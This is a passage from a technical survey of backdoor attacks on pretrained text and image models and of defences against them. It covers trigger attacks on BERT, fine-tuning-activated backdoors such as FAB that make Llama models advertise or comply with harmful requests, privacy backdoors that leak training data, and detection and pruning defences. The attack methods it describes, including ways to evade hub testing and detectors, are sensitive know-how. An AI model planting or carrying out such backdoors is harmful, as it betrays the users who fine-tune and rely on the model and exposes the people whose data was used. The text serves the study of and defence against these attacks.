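where w₁ and w₂ are the two rows of W. Replacing v with −v reverses the sign of the first term, so a pair of opposite vectors reaches both classes unless the difference in biases outweighs that term. With more classes there is no such guarantee, and six triggers can reach at most six labels.

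The label a trigger produced also changed between fine-tuning runs that differed only in random seed. A likely reason is that the new output layer keeps its random starting weights in directions that only triggered inputs use. An attacker who can query the finished model can find out which label the trigger produces by submitting the trigger alone.

### How well NeuBA worked

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues planted six triggers in each of four models: the language models BERT and RoBERTa and the image models VGG-16 and ViT. BERT's triggers were rare symbols such as "≈" and "⊕", and the image triggers were small checkerboard patches in the bottom right corner. They then fine-tuned all of each model's weights, using three text tasks for the language models and three image tasks for the image models. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) separately for each label, counting only inputs from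 other classes. The ASR ranged from 91.9% to 100%, and performance on clean inputs stayed within half a point of an unattacked model's.

Those figures use the best result for each label, and some runs did much worse. For positive film reviews with BERT, the average was 93.1% with a standard deviation of 13.7 points across five runs. Every task also had only two classes, including the traffic-sign task, which used two signs from a much larger set.

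Trigger words that also appeared in the user's training data gave an average ASR below 20% on a spam-detection task. The ASR was much higher for words whose vectors differed from those of any word in the data. A higher learning rate also weakened the backdoor in BERT, but had less effect on VGG-16.

NeuBA was less flexible in image networks with batch normalisation, a common component that rescales features using their average and spread. In a VGG network with this component, all six triggers produced the same label on two of the three tasks, so the attacker could not trigger the other label. In Jin and colleagues' later test on a fully tuned ResNet-50, which also uses batch normalisation, the attack had almost no effect.

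### Other ways to reach an unknown task

*Removing Backdoors in Pre-trained Models by Regularized Continual Pre-training* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2023) compared NeuBA with two other attacks on BERT. One was POR, which Shen and colleagues introduced in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021). Like NeuBA, POR ties each trigger to its own fixed vector, but its triggers are rare strings such as "cf" and "tq".

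The other was *BadPre* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2021), which doesn't use target vectors. BERT learns from ordinary text by predicting hidden words. *BadPre* inserted a trigger into some of the sentences and replaced the correct answers with random words. The model learned to produce the wrong features whenever a trigger was present. Replacing the answers with antonyms did not work, perhaps because a word and its antonym fit the same contexts and so teach the model similar features.

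Chen and colleagues tested BadPre on ten tasks, including some that don't assign one label to a whole text. The score for finding names in text fell from 88.0 with a clean model to 40.9 with the backdoored one, and a question-answering score fell from 75.0 to 60.9. The paper's headline figure, a performance drop of up to 100%, comes from a grammar task scored by a correlation coefficient. The coefficient fell to zero, which means the model did no better than chance, not that it got every answer wrong.

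On film reviews, accuracy with a trigger fell to 51.3%, about what a model would score if it gave every review the same label. Zhu and colleagues found that BadPre does tend to give inputs with a trigger the same label, although it was designed only to cause wrong answers. They measured each trigger's ASR for the label it produced most reliably, again counting only inputs from other classes. On AG News, a set of news stories in four topics, BadPre's best trigger had an ASR of 98.8%, compared with 99.6% for NeuBA's and 97.4% for POR's. The average over all triggers was 98.0% for BadPre, 84.7% for NeuBA and 67.7% for POR. NeuBA can therefore work on tasks with more than two classes, but not with every trigger.

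BadEncoder, an attack on image encoders, requires the attacker to know at least one class in the user's task. The attacker collects reference pictures of that class and trains the encoder to give triggered images features similar to theirs. The user's own training then completes the backdoor, as in Latent Backdoor. Needing to know a class makes the attack somewhat less general, but it lets the attacker choose the label that triggered images receive. In Sha and colleagues' test, one epoch of full fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor.

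These attacks on image models all target classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image. An object detector draws a box around each object and labels it, and a segmentation model also marks the object's pixels. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition*, found that ordinary image backdoors seldom carry over to such tasks. In their tests, BadNets had an ASR of nearly 100% on ImageNet classification but 0.03% in a detector built on the same encoder. For a detector, success meant drawing a box with the attacker's class around the trigger.

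The Pretrained Trojan attack changes both the trigger and the way the model learns it. The attacker redraws a picture, such as a cartoon character, in the colours and texture of the target class, such as bananas. Detectors and classifiers both use texture, so this makes the trigger easier to carry over. The attacker then places the trigger alone on a white background, at random sizes and positions, and adds 1,300 such images to the training set with the label "banana". Because these images contain nothing else, the model has to link the label to the trigger itself. In detection, the attack success rate was 88.2% with white backgrounds and 20.4% when the same trigger was pasted onto ordinary photographs.

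The attack also worked on the COCO dataset, where the ASR was 86.6% to 99.0% for detection, depending on the target class, and 88.9% to 99.6% for segmentation. In all these tests, the user froze the encoder and trained only the detector or segmentation model on top. When Liu and colleagues also trained the encoder's later layers, the detection ASR on ImageNet fell below 20% within six epochs.

| Attack | What the attacker must know about the task | What the user trained | ASR afterwards |
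|---|---|---|---|
| NeuBA | Nothing | BERT and output layer | 99.6%, four news topics |
| POR | Nothing | BERT and output layer | 97.4%, four news topics |
| BadPre | Nothing | BERT and output layer | 98.8%, four news topics |
| BadEncoder | One class | Whole image model, one epoch | 12.7%, ten image classes |
| BadEncoder | One class | Detector only | 0.4%, COCO |
| Pretrained Trojan | One class | Detector only | 86.6–99.0%, COCO |
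| Pretrained Trojan | One class | Detector and later encoder layers | Below 20%, ImageNet |

The rows differ in too many ways for us to rank the attacks. BadEncoder's detection result also comes from a paper proposing a competing attack, which reached an ASR of only 37.6% on the same kind of encoder, one trained without labels. Still, both image attacks became much weaker once the user trained the encoder, while the text attacks remained effective. The low learning rates typical for BERT may explain part of this difference.

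These results are from 2021 to 2023. BERT has about 110 million parameters, so results on it are weak evidence about the much larger language models that people download now.

### Side effects on unrelated tasks

Even a backdoor made for one task can affect others. In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained backdoored language models to classify film reviews, with the word "Trump" as the trigger and "positive" or "negative" as the target label. They then froze the encoder and trained a new output layer for a different task, as a downstream user might. One of the new tasks was to sort short descriptions into 14 categories, such as company, athlete and animal.

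The backdoored BERT with the target "negative" put 6.1% of clean descriptions in the category "animal". When the researchers replaced the first word of each description with "Trump", it put 99.9% there. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P(k) ln(P(k)/Q(k)),

where P(k) is the share of triggered inputs that get label k and Q(k) is the share of clean ones. The divergence is zero if the trigger doesn't change the shares. Here almost all of it comes from one term,

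0.9988 × ln(0.9988/0.0609) ≈ 2.79.

The cause appears to be the same as in NeuBA, although nobody chose a vector here. Training on the film reviews pushed triggered inputs into their own region of feature space, and the new output layer gave that whole region one label. Sometimes this label resembled the backdoor's original target. For example, a backdoor with the target "sports" made the new model predict "athlete". But the target "science and technology" led to "animal", so resemblance between labels can't be the whole explanation.

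These side effects can harm users the attacker never meant to target, particularly if the trigger is a common name. They can also expose the attacker, because a user who notices that one word changes every answer may become suspicious. Zhang, Shen and colleagues showed that an attacker can reduce the side effects by training on several other tasks at the same time, using examples that contain the trigger but have correct labels. With four such tasks, the divergence on ten new ones was mostly below 0.1, while the original backdoor still worked nearly every time. Odd behaviour on unrelated tasks is therefore a useful warning sign, but its absence is weak evidence that a model is clean.

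The frozen encoder limits how far these results apply. The clean test descriptions were split evenly among the 14 categories, about 7.1% each, but the model classified 17.4% of them as albums and only 1.4% as written works. A user who got such poor results would probably train more of the model, which might weaken the side effects.

### Removing the backdoor before anyone fine-tunes

A hub could try to clean each model once, before users download it. Like the attacker, the hub doesn't know the users' tasks, so it can't use their labelled data. Zhu and colleagues designed RECIPE for this situation. It needs access to the weights and some clean text, but no labels or knowledge of the trigger.

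They started from the observation that triggered inputs activate partly different neurons from clean ones in a backdoored BERT, while in a clean BERT the two sets overlap heavily. RECIPE doesn't try to identify those neurons, however. It continues the model's pretraining on clean text while minimising

Σ ‖Wᵢ‖ + L_PT,

where the sum runs over the weights Wᵢ of chosen layers and ‖Wᵢ‖ is their norm. The first term shrinks all these weights. The second restores the ones that ordinary text needs, but gives little support to weights that matter only when the trigger is present. In effect, the penalty is a strong form of weight decay.

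With 20,000 text passages, RECIPE reduced the ASR of NeuBA's best trigger from 99.9% to 8.1%, averaged over three tasks. Accuracy on film reviews fell from 92.2% to 90.1%. The remaining ASR on this task was 12.3%, which is close to the ordinary error rate, since a model with that accuracy mislabels about one review in ten without any trigger. RECIPE also worked against POR and BadPre, and against an attacker who had added the same weight penalty while planting the backdoor. It was less effective against triggers made of common phrases such as "at noon", which still had an ASR of 23.6% on film reviews.

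Both terms are necessary. Against BadPre on film reviews, continued pretraining without the penalty left an ASR of 95.5%, and the penalty alone cut clean accuracy to 82.6%. The strength of the penalty also matters:

| Strength of the penalty | Clean accuracy | ASR of the best trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.7% | 96.8% |
| 0.5 | 91.3% | 18.3% |
| 1 | 90.1% | 12.7% |
| 1.5 | 84.9% | 17.7% |

A hub would have trouble choosing the right setting for an unfamiliar model. It can't measure the attack success rate (ASR) without the trigger, and clean accuracy, which it can measure, is highest where the defence failed. Clean accuracy may also fail to show that the defence was stopped too early. In one run, ASR dropped sharply only in the third epoch, while clean accuracy was steady throughout.

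In a less favourable test in *The Ripple Effect*, RECIPE nearly eliminated the side effects of a backdoored news classifier, but clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 26.5%, close to guessing among four topics. If the researchers put the old output layer back on the changed encoder, accuracy could have collapsed even though the features were still useful. Zhu and colleagues always fine-tuned for the task after cleaning, as a user would. But if the features themselves were ruined, the side effects may have disappeared only because the model could barely distinguish between inputs.

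*Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tries to find the triggers first, because the trigger words stay the same after fine-tuning. Earlier detectors looked for suspicious patterns in the model's features, but fine-tuning changes the features, so a pattern recorded beforehand may no longer match. *Patronus* assumes that the defender can read all the weights and has a small set of clean text, but doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor.

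The search relies on how attacks like NeuBA and POR rearrange features. A trigger moves an input's features far from their original position, close to those of other inputs with the same trigger and away from those of inputs with different triggers. Zhao and colleagues measured this in BERT using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The features of a text with and without a trigger had a similarity of 0.97 in a clean model and 0.08 in a backdoored one. Different texts with the same trigger had a similarity of 0.65 in the clean model and 0.99 in the backdoored one.

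Patronus looks for several words at once that produce this pattern. Words are discrete, so it can't adjust them gradually as one could adjust pixels. It instead uses the gradient to estimate how the search loss L would change if another word w replaced the current candidate t, and picks the word with the lowest value of

(e_w − e_t) · ∇L,

where e_w and e_t are the two words' vectors and the gradient is taken with respect to e_t. For words that the model splits into pieces, it searches a list of 7,000 whole words. The defender can then block inputs that contain the triggers it finds, and train the model to stop responding to them.

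A list of known triggers has an advantage over filters that only look for out-of-place words. One such filter, ONION, tests the effect of removing one word at a time, so Chen and colleagues evaded it by inserting two triggers side by side.

Zhao and colleagues report that Patronus detected at least 98.3% of backdoors in tests on 15 language models and nine tasks, and reduced the ASR to the level of clean models. The detection figure is recall, so it doesn't measure how often the method raises false alarms. The search depends on the tight, separate clusters that fixed target vectors create. It may miss a backdoor that gives triggered inputs the features of an ordinary class, as BadEncoder does for images, or one whose trigger is a sentence structure rather than a word.

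## Backdoors that fine-tuning switches on

Most of the backdoors described so far already work in the model the attacker publishes, so anyone who knows the trigger can test that model for them. A fine-tuning-activated backdoor is inactive in the published model and becomes active when a user fine-tunes the model on clean data. A hub that tests uploads may therefore miss the backdoor, even if it knows the exact trigger.

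### Why a test before fine-tuning can miss

A test before fine-tuning measures the model at its released weights θ, but the user deploys it at θ + Δ, where Δ is the change that fine-tuning makes. Suppose a yellow square triggers two signals inside a model, one that raises the score for "no tumour" by 6 and one that lowers it by 6. The signals cancel, so the square doesn't affect the answer. If fine-tuning weakens the second signal from 6 to 1, the square will raise the score by 5.

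Training on clean data hardly changes weights that only the trigger uses, so the lowering signal has to depend on weights that clean training does change. It could depend on the output layer, which users with a new task usually discard. In practice, attackers train the released weights so that the backdoor fails at θ and works at θ + Δ, rather than setting up the cancellation by hand. This requires some way of predicting Δ.

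### Predicting the user's updates

Hibernated Backdoor, which Ning and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes the attacker's gradient agree with the user's, so that training on clean data also trains the backdoor. Kurita and colleagues had only penalised conflict between the two gradients. According to *Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Hibernated Backdoor does this by maximising the mutual information between the gradients of clean and triggered examples, that is, how much can be learned about one from the other.

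Suppose the attacker's loss on a triggered image is 5 at release, so the model gives the target class a probability of e^(−5), or about 0.7%. If each clean step lowered this loss by 0.01, it would be 0.1 after 490 steps, and the probability would be about 90%. But gradients that align on the attacker's data may not align on the user's, so Li and colleagues say the attacker needs the user's data or a close substitute.

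Finetuning-Activated Backdoor (FAB) simulates the fine-tuning instead. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, developed it for language models. At each step of the attack, they copied the current weights, fine-tuned the copy for 50 steps on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, and measured how far the copy was from the behaviour they wanted. They then adjusted the original weights to reduce

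λ₁ L_reg(θ) + λ₂ L_adv(ft(θ)) + λ₃ L_adv(θ + ε),

where ft(θ) is the fine-tuned copy, ε is random noise, and L_adv is low when the model shows the planted behaviour. L_reg penalises differences between the outputs of the released model and those of a benign one. The noise term makes the attack less dependent on the particular fine-tuning that the attacker simulated.

FAB's main experiments need no trigger in the prompt, because fine-tuning alone brings out the behaviour. In one experiment, the attacked model was to mention McDonald's in its answers. In another, it was to comply with harmful requests. The table gives the share of answers that showed each behaviour:

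| User's fine-tuning data | Advertising, attacked Phi-2 | Harmful answers, attacked Llama-3.2-3B | Harmful answers, ordinary Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| General instructions | 0.6% | 55.5% | 11.0% |
| Code | 47.2% | 89.9% | 42.7% |
| Mathematics | 65.3% | 94.7% | 24.2% |
| Medical questions | 43.8% | 92.1% | 22.5% |

Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakens an ordinary model's safety training, so the last column is needed to tell how much of the effect comes from FAB. After fine-tuning on code, for example, FAB accounts for roughly 47 of the 89.9 percentage points.

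FAB's results suggest that the attack does not need strong similarity between the attacker's task and the user's, although Jin and colleagues write that it assumes this. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model advertised in only 2.1% of answers when the attacker had simulated fine-tuning on the same medical dataset that the user later chose, but in 40.1% when the attacker had used Alpaca instead. Gloaguen and colleagues think that the attack fails when the user's examples contradict the planted behaviour, as general instruction data do by teaching the model to answer ordinary questions without advertising. FAB therefore seems to depend on the user's data not conflicting with the planted behaviour.

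Gloaguen and colleagues describe FAB as robust to the user's training choices, but their results vary widely. On the medical data, the advertising rate averaged 4.8% at a learning rate of 0.00001, 43.6% at 0.00005 and 0.6% at 0.0001. Replacing the AdamW optimiser with plain gradient descent cut the rate to 0.4%. This variation may not matter to an attacker, since a popular model has many users and the attack need only work for some of them. Gloaguen and colleagues tested no model above 3 billion parameters, which the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) still lists among FAB's limitations.

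The simplest defence is to repeat safety tests after fine-tuning. The planted behaviour appeared within a few hundred steps, so users could catch it early. Gloaguen and colleagues also suggest adding noise to the released weights or storing them at lower precision, since these changes can make the behaviour appear without training.

Li and colleagues applied a similar simulation to CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. Their attack, Dormant Backdoor, does use a trigger, a faint pattern over the whole image. They optimise the trigger and the weights together so that the model differs as little as possible from a clean model before the simulated fine-tuning, but afterwards responds to the trigger and remains accurate on clean images. Using only ImageNet, they produced a backdoor with an attack success rate (ASR) below 1% at release and above 99% after LoRA fine-tuning on any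 of five other datasets.

The user fine-tuned on only 16 images per class, so the weights may not have moved far. BadCLIP, an earlier attack that is already active at release, still had an ASR of 98.1% after fine-tuning on one of the five datasets, but only 74.2% on another. Much of Dormant Backdoor's advantage on the first dataset was therefore that it was hidden before fine-tuning, not that it worked better afterwards.

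Li and colleagues claim that the attacker needs no prior knowledge of the user's task. But their attack relies on a concept such as "dog" having similar features across datasets, and in each test the target was the first class in the user's dataset, which an attacker who knew nothing about the user's labels couldn't choose. The results are better evidence that the attack works without access to the user's images than that it works for any task.

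### Poison-then-Hide

Jin and colleagues designed the Poison-then-Hide attack for image encoders that the user fine-tunes in full. The attacker works in three stages, using a stand-in dataset for the task and target class they expect.

The attacker first creates the trigger by fine-tuning ten clean copies of the encoder on the stand-in data, then searching for one pattern that makes all ten choose the target class but has no such effect on the original model. The pattern covers the whole image and changes each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A trigger made with only one copy was unreliable, and using more than five helped little. Because the copies are clean, the search exploits weaknesses that fine-tuned models tend to share, so some of the trigger's effect may not depend on the poisoned weights.

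The attacker then poisons 5% of the stand-in data by adding the trigger and setting the label to the target, and trains the encoder on the full set. The encoder learns the user's kind of task and the backdoor at the same time. Penalties during training keep its weights and outputs close to those of the original, so it remains useful as a general model.

Finally, the attacker hides the backdoor by training the model to reduce

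max(0, 2 + z_target − z_other)

on triggered images, where z_target is the target's score and z_other is the highest score of any other class. If these scores are 6 and 4, the penalty is 4. It reaches zero once the target's score is at least 2 below the other. This training suppresses the target label but doesn't necessarily erase the features that the trigger produces, and clean fine-tuning may link those features to the target again. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established the mechanism.

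They tested the attack on ResNet-18, ResNet-50, CLIP and DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. The encoders had been pretrained on ImageNet or CIFAR10, and the users' tasks came from four other datasets: SVHN (house numbers), RESISC and UC Merced (aerial images), and Camelyon17 (tissue images). The table compares Poison-then-Hide with four earlier attacks on a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned by the user on RESISC, with "parking lot" as the target class.

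| Attack | ASR at release | ASR after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Poison-then-Hide | 0.01% | 87.05% |
| FAB, adapted to images | 97.25% | 22.40% |
| Hibernated Backdoor | 6.96% | 12.30% |
| Latent Backdoor | 1.27% | 2.26% |
| NeuBA (any misclassification) | 97.81% | 7.46% |

The 0.01% figure doesn't show that a working classifier ignores the trigger, because the released model classified only 2.09% of clean RESISC images correctly, about what guessing among 45 classes would give. But poor accuracy alone doesn't guarantee a low ASR, since the adapted FAB had similar accuracy at release and an ASR of 97.25%. That result also suggests that the adaptation is a poor substitute for the original FAB, which was nearly inactive in released language models. Jin and colleagues did not compare their attack with Dormant Backdoor.

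Poison-then-Hide had a smaller lead on other tasks. With a ResNet-18 on SVHN, fine-tuning raised its ASR from 7.2% to 54.1%, while Hibernated Backdoor's rose from 11.7% to 53.8%. On RESISC, its ASR after fine-tuning was 60.4% with CLIP, lower than with ResNet-50. In a single test with LoRA, its ASR was still 55.0%.

### What the success rate hides

Latent Backdoor's results on Camelyon17 have already shown that an attack can fail despite a high ASR. Its plain ASR was 57.02%, but its flip rate was only 1.89%. NeuBA's ASR of 15.66% on the same test can mislead for another reason. It counts every misclassified triggered image, but the model also misclassified 15.61% of clean images, so the trigger evidently had almost no effect.

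The flip rate also shows more clearly how much better Poison-then-Hide was than the other attacks. On Camelyon17 with ResNet-50, its flip rate was 71.8%, compared with 63.3% for Hibernated Backdoor and 58.3% for FAB, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. In ten paired runs, its plain ASR was 3.6 points above Hibernated Backdoor's. On UC Merced, its flip rate was 87.5%, far above the 17.9% for FAB, the next best.

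The attack failed when the user's images looked too different from the attacker's. The flip rate was only 0.04% when the user fine-tuned on MNIST's handwritten digits instead of house numbers. The models gave the target answer, the digit 2, for 10.32% of the images without a trigger, so the plain ASR of 10.37% is little evidence that any of the backdoor remained.

The attack can also fail if the user's data contains clean, correctly labelled copies of too many of the images that the attacker poisoned. When Jin and colleagues included copies of a quarter of these images, the ASR averaged 46.7% but varied widely between runs. With three quarters it was 7.2%, and with all of them it was zero. An attacker who takes images from a popular public dataset therefore risks users training on the same ones.

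A backdoor appears more likely to survive fine-tuning if the model has already learned the user's kind of task. Among Poison-then-Hide models saved at different points in the poisoning stage, those with higher clean accuracy on RESISC tended to have a higher ASR after fine-tuning (correlation 0.54). Jin and colleagues suggest that the backdoor then shares features with the clean task, which makes it harder for fine-tuning to erase. But Hibernated Backdoor's ASR stayed low even though it also learned the task fairly well, with 68% accuracy before release. The trigger also matters, since fine-tuning erased most of the effect when Jin and colleagues replaced the optimised pattern with random noise, a wave pattern or Latent Backdoor's trigger.

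### Detectors

Jin and colleagues tested two standard detectors on the RESISC models. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for a small patch that makes the model assign any image to that class, and it flags the model if one class needs an unusually small patch. It flagged none of the five released models and one of the five fine-tuned ones, but that model's true target class was not among the five ranked most suspicious. DECREE searches for a small patch that makes an encoder produce nearly the same features for different images. It flagged none of the models before or after fine-tuning.

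Both methods probably failed because they favour compact triggers, while this one is spread thinly over the whole image. The failures on fine-tuned models matter most, because the backdoor was active in those models. Testing after fine-tuning is therefore necessary but may not be enough if the tester doesn't know the trigger.

DeDe is a filter designed to reject individual images that contain a trigger. It reduced the attack success rate on ResNet-50 from 87.1% to 17.7%, but only by also rejecting 79% of clean images. Among the triggered images it let through, the attack succeeded 95.6% of the time. Pruning the encoder before fine-tuning weakened the backdoor but didn't remove it.

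The one clear success was CLIP-Inspector. Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Inspector*, built it for CLIP models whose encoders stay frozen while a small added network learns the task. For each class, it looks for a faint change to the whole image that makes unrelated photographs look like that class to the model. The search uses about 1,000 unlabelled photographs and tries to increase

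s_c(x + δ) − max s_k(x + δ),

where δ is the change, s_c is the score of the class under test, and the maximum is over the other classes k. A backdoored class should be much easier to reach than the rest. The detector scores each class by how often the change works and how easily the search finds it, and flags the model if one class stands at least two standard deviations above the average. In Jindal and colleagues' own tests, it classified 47 of 50 models correctly.

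Jin and colleagues adapted CLIP-Inspector to fully fine-tuned models, and it flagged all five CLIP models that they had attacked. They then repaired the models by training them on correctly labeled images that contained the reconstructed trigger. This cut the true trigger's ASR to 2.15%, with a clean accuracy of 95.07%. RESISC has 45 classes, so a clean model would have an ASR of roughly 2.2%.

This is strong evidence against the attack on CLIP, but it comes from only five models and includes no false-alarm rate. The tested models also appear to have been fine-tuned already, since their accuracy after repair almost equals the fine-tuned models' accuracy before repair. If so, the result isn't evidence that a hub could find the dormant backdoor in the released encoder.

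### Fine-tuning that stores the user's data

Fine-tuning can also activate a backdoor that leaks training data rather than causing wrong answers. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) modified a model so that fine-tuning writes some of the user's training examples into its weights. An attacker who later obtains those weights can extract the examples.

The basic device is a "data trap", a ReLU neuron that the attacker sets to fire on very few inputs. Suppose one training example x̂ activates it. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the neuron's output, and η the learning rate. A step of plain gradient descent then changes the neuron's incoming weights and bias by

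−ηg x̂ and −ηg.

The attacker knows the original weights and bias, so dividing the change in the weights by the change in the bias recovers x̂. For instance, if x̂ is an image of three pixels with values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and ηg is 10, the weights change by −2, −9 and −5, and the bias by −10. Division gives back the three pixel values.

Later training must not overwrite this record. After the step, the neuron's weighted sum for any other input x is lower by

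ηg(x̂ · x + 1).

Pixel values are never negative, so in the example the sum falls by at least 10. If that drop stops the neuron from firing again, the neuron receives no further gradient. It then preserves the user's data, for the same reason that a dormant neuron can preserve a backdoor through fine-tuning.

The trap closes only if g is positive, so Feng and Tramèr amplify the neuron's output so much that, when it fires, the model predicts an essentially random class. With C classes, the prediction is wrong with probability 1 − 1/C, and the training update then pushes the neuron's output down. If the prediction is right, the trap opens further and later examples corrupt the captured one. With 64 traps and ten classes, an attacker could expect to capture about 58 examples if every trap caught exactly one at a time.

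Feng and Tramèr also built traps into BERT and a vision transformer, and recovered dozens of training examples after full fine-tuning. BERT yielded nearly complete questions, including one about how the date of Easter is determined, and the vision transformer yielded recognisable grey images. The traps reduced the models' accuracy. In some fine-tuning runs, a trap that failed to close could ruin the model, and the published results include only runs where this didn't happen. Feng and Tramèr argue that a user whose training failed would probably try again with other settings.

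An attacker who can only query the finished model can still use a prepared neuron to determine with certainty whether one chosen example was in the training data. For a small network, Feng and Tramèr also reconstructed a training image with fewer than 10,000 queries.

Such a neuron also weakens differential privacy, a common protection that adds noise during training and sets a provable limit on how much anyone can learn from the model about any one training example. Developers often accept a loose limit because they expect actual leakage to be well below it. With a prepared model, Feng and Tramèr measured leakage close to the limit.

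A privacy backdoor harms the people whose records the user trained on, such as a hospital's patients, while a triggered backdoor harms people who rely on the model's answers. To exploit a privacy backdoor, the attacker needs access to the fine-tuned model but doesn't have to get a trigger into an input. The user may provide that access by uploading the model to a hub or offering it as a service. The model can leak those records even if it answers every question correctly, so neither its ASR nor its clean accuracy measures the harm.

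Wen and colleagues independently developed a weaker but easier attack in a 2024 paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors*. Their altered models make it easier to tell whether an example was in the training data, and the method works on image encoders and language models. Gloaguen and colleagues cite a 2025 attack by Zhexin Zhang and colleagues in which the publisher of an open language model can recover a user's fine-tuning data after gaining access to the fine-tuned model.

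## Pruning neurons that clean data leaves idle

Fine-tuning on clean data hardly changes a dormant neuron, one that outputs zero on every ordinary input, because the neuron receives no gradient. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, proposed removing such neurons. The model can do without them on ordinary inputs, and removing them disables any backdoor that depends on them. The user needs some clean data but doesn't need to know the trigger.

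### The pruning defence

Liu and colleagues considered a customer who pays an untrusted company to train a network, and who holds clean, labelled examples that the company has never seen. The customer runs these examples through the network and records the average activation of each neuron in a chosen layer. In a convolutional network, a "neuron" here is a whole channel, which detects the same feature everywhere in the image. The customer then removes neurons one at a time, from least to most active, measures accuracy on clean data after each removal, and stops when it falls below a limit chosen in advance.

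Suppose a layer has four channels with these average activations:

| Channel | Clean images | Images with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 8 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| D | 5 | 5 |

Removing A changes nothing, since no input uses it. Removing B disables the backdoor and has almost no effect on clean images. Removing C lowers clean accuracy, so the customer stops. Liu and colleagues saw roughly these three phases in real networks. The customer can't tell when the backdoor disappears, because clean accuracy is about the same before and after. They can only keep pruning until accuracy drops and hope that the backdoor's channels were removed first.

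They tested the defence on three backdoored networks. One recognised the faces of 1,283 people, and a particular pair of sunglasses made it identify anyone as one chosen person. Another recognised spoken digits, and a noise pattern made it answer with the next digit up. For the third, they repeated the BadNets attack on US traffic signs, using a sticker that made the network confuse three types of sign. They pruned only the last convolutional layer of each network, because removing channels has a larger effect in later layers.

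The backdoors kept working until 68% to 82% of the layer's channels were gone, and then failed abruptly. When the researchers stopped pruning after a 4-point loss of clean accuracy, the attack success rate (ASR) had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The traffic-sign figure uses a different definition. It is the share of the network's accuracy that the sticker destroys,

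1 − (accuracy with the sticker)/(accuracy without it),

so after pruning the sticker still cost the network about a third of its accuracy.

Some later studies prune much less than was needed to disable the backdoors in the three networks above. When Jin and colleagues apply this defence, they remove the least active 20% of channels in each of the later layers, regardless of the effect on accuracy. In those three networks, a cut of that size would have removed only channels that neither clean nor triggered inputs used.

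### The pruning-aware attack

An attacker who expects pruning can keep the backdoor out of idle neurons. Liu and colleagues built such an attack in four steps:

1. Train the network on clean data.
2. Remove the neurons that are dormant on clean data, as the defender would.
3. Train the smaller network on poisoned data. If it can't learn both the task and the backdoor, put a neuron back and train again.
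4. Restore the other removed neurons, with lower biases so that they stay dormant.

The last step is necessary because the customer ordered a network of a certain size and would notice missing channels. Lowering a restored neuron's bias keeps it inactive on clean data. For example, if its weighted sum reaches at most 4, subtracting 5 from the bias brings the maximum down to −1, so the ReLU outputs zero. The restored neurons are the least active, so the defender removes them first, and the backdoor is in the neurons that remain.

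Clean and triggered inputs can share neurons because a ReLU neuron's output has no upper limit. For example, a channel might output between 1 and 3 on ordinary faces and 9 on a face with the sunglasses. If the next layer reacts strongly only above 6, the channel can help process ordinary faces and also carry the backdoor. Liu and colleagues suggest that a backdoor could also work by suppressing neurons that clean inputs activate, which would leave no extra activity to find.

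In the attacked face network, about 84% of the last convolutional layer's channels were dormant on both clean and triggered inputs. The attack confined all activity to about 15% of the channels in the speech network and 3% in the traffic-sign network.

Pruning now reduced clean accuracy before it weakened the backdoor. On faces, the ASR eventually dropped, but by then clean accuracy was below 23%. On speech, pruning enough to reduce the ASR to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55 points, compared with 4 points for the ordinary attack. On traffic signs, the ASR stayed high even as pruning reduced clean accuracy.

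On traffic signs, the attack had an ASR of 90% before any defence, compared with 99% for the ordinary attack, and clean accuracy was about 3 points lower. On the other two tasks, both figures were nearly unchanged.

### Fine-pruning

Liu and colleagues responded with fine-pruning, in which the defender first prunes the dormant neurons and then fine-tunes the remaining network on clean data. If the attacker put the backdoor in dormant neurons, pruning should remove it, and fine-tuning restores the lost accuracy. If the attacker moved the backdoor into neurons that clean data uses, those neurons receive gradients, so fine-tuning can change them.

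The results cover both attacks on all three networks. The clean accuracy columns give the values before any defence and after fine-pruning.

| Network | Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, fine-tuning only | ASR, fine-pruning | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Faces | Pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% | 97.4% | 97.7% |
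| Speech | Ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| Speech | Pruning-aware | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% | 84.9% | 87.3% |
| Traffic signs | Pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% | 82.0% | 87.4% |

Fine-pruning nearly eliminated the face and speech backdoors while lowering accuracy by at most 0.2 points. It greatly weakened the traffic-sign backdoor but did not remove it. The ASR was 28.8% and clean accuracy was 87.3%, so the network handled about 62% of stickered signs correctly, up from less than 1% before the defence.

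The traffic-sign results fit the explanation well. Fine-tuning alone did little against the ordinary backdoor, which was in dormant neurons, but much more against the pruning-aware one. The other results are harder to explain this way. On faces, fine-tuning alone removed the ordinary backdoor completely, although dormant neurons should have kept it. Perhaps those neurons had low average activation but were active on a few clean faces, or fine-tuning changed the layers around them.

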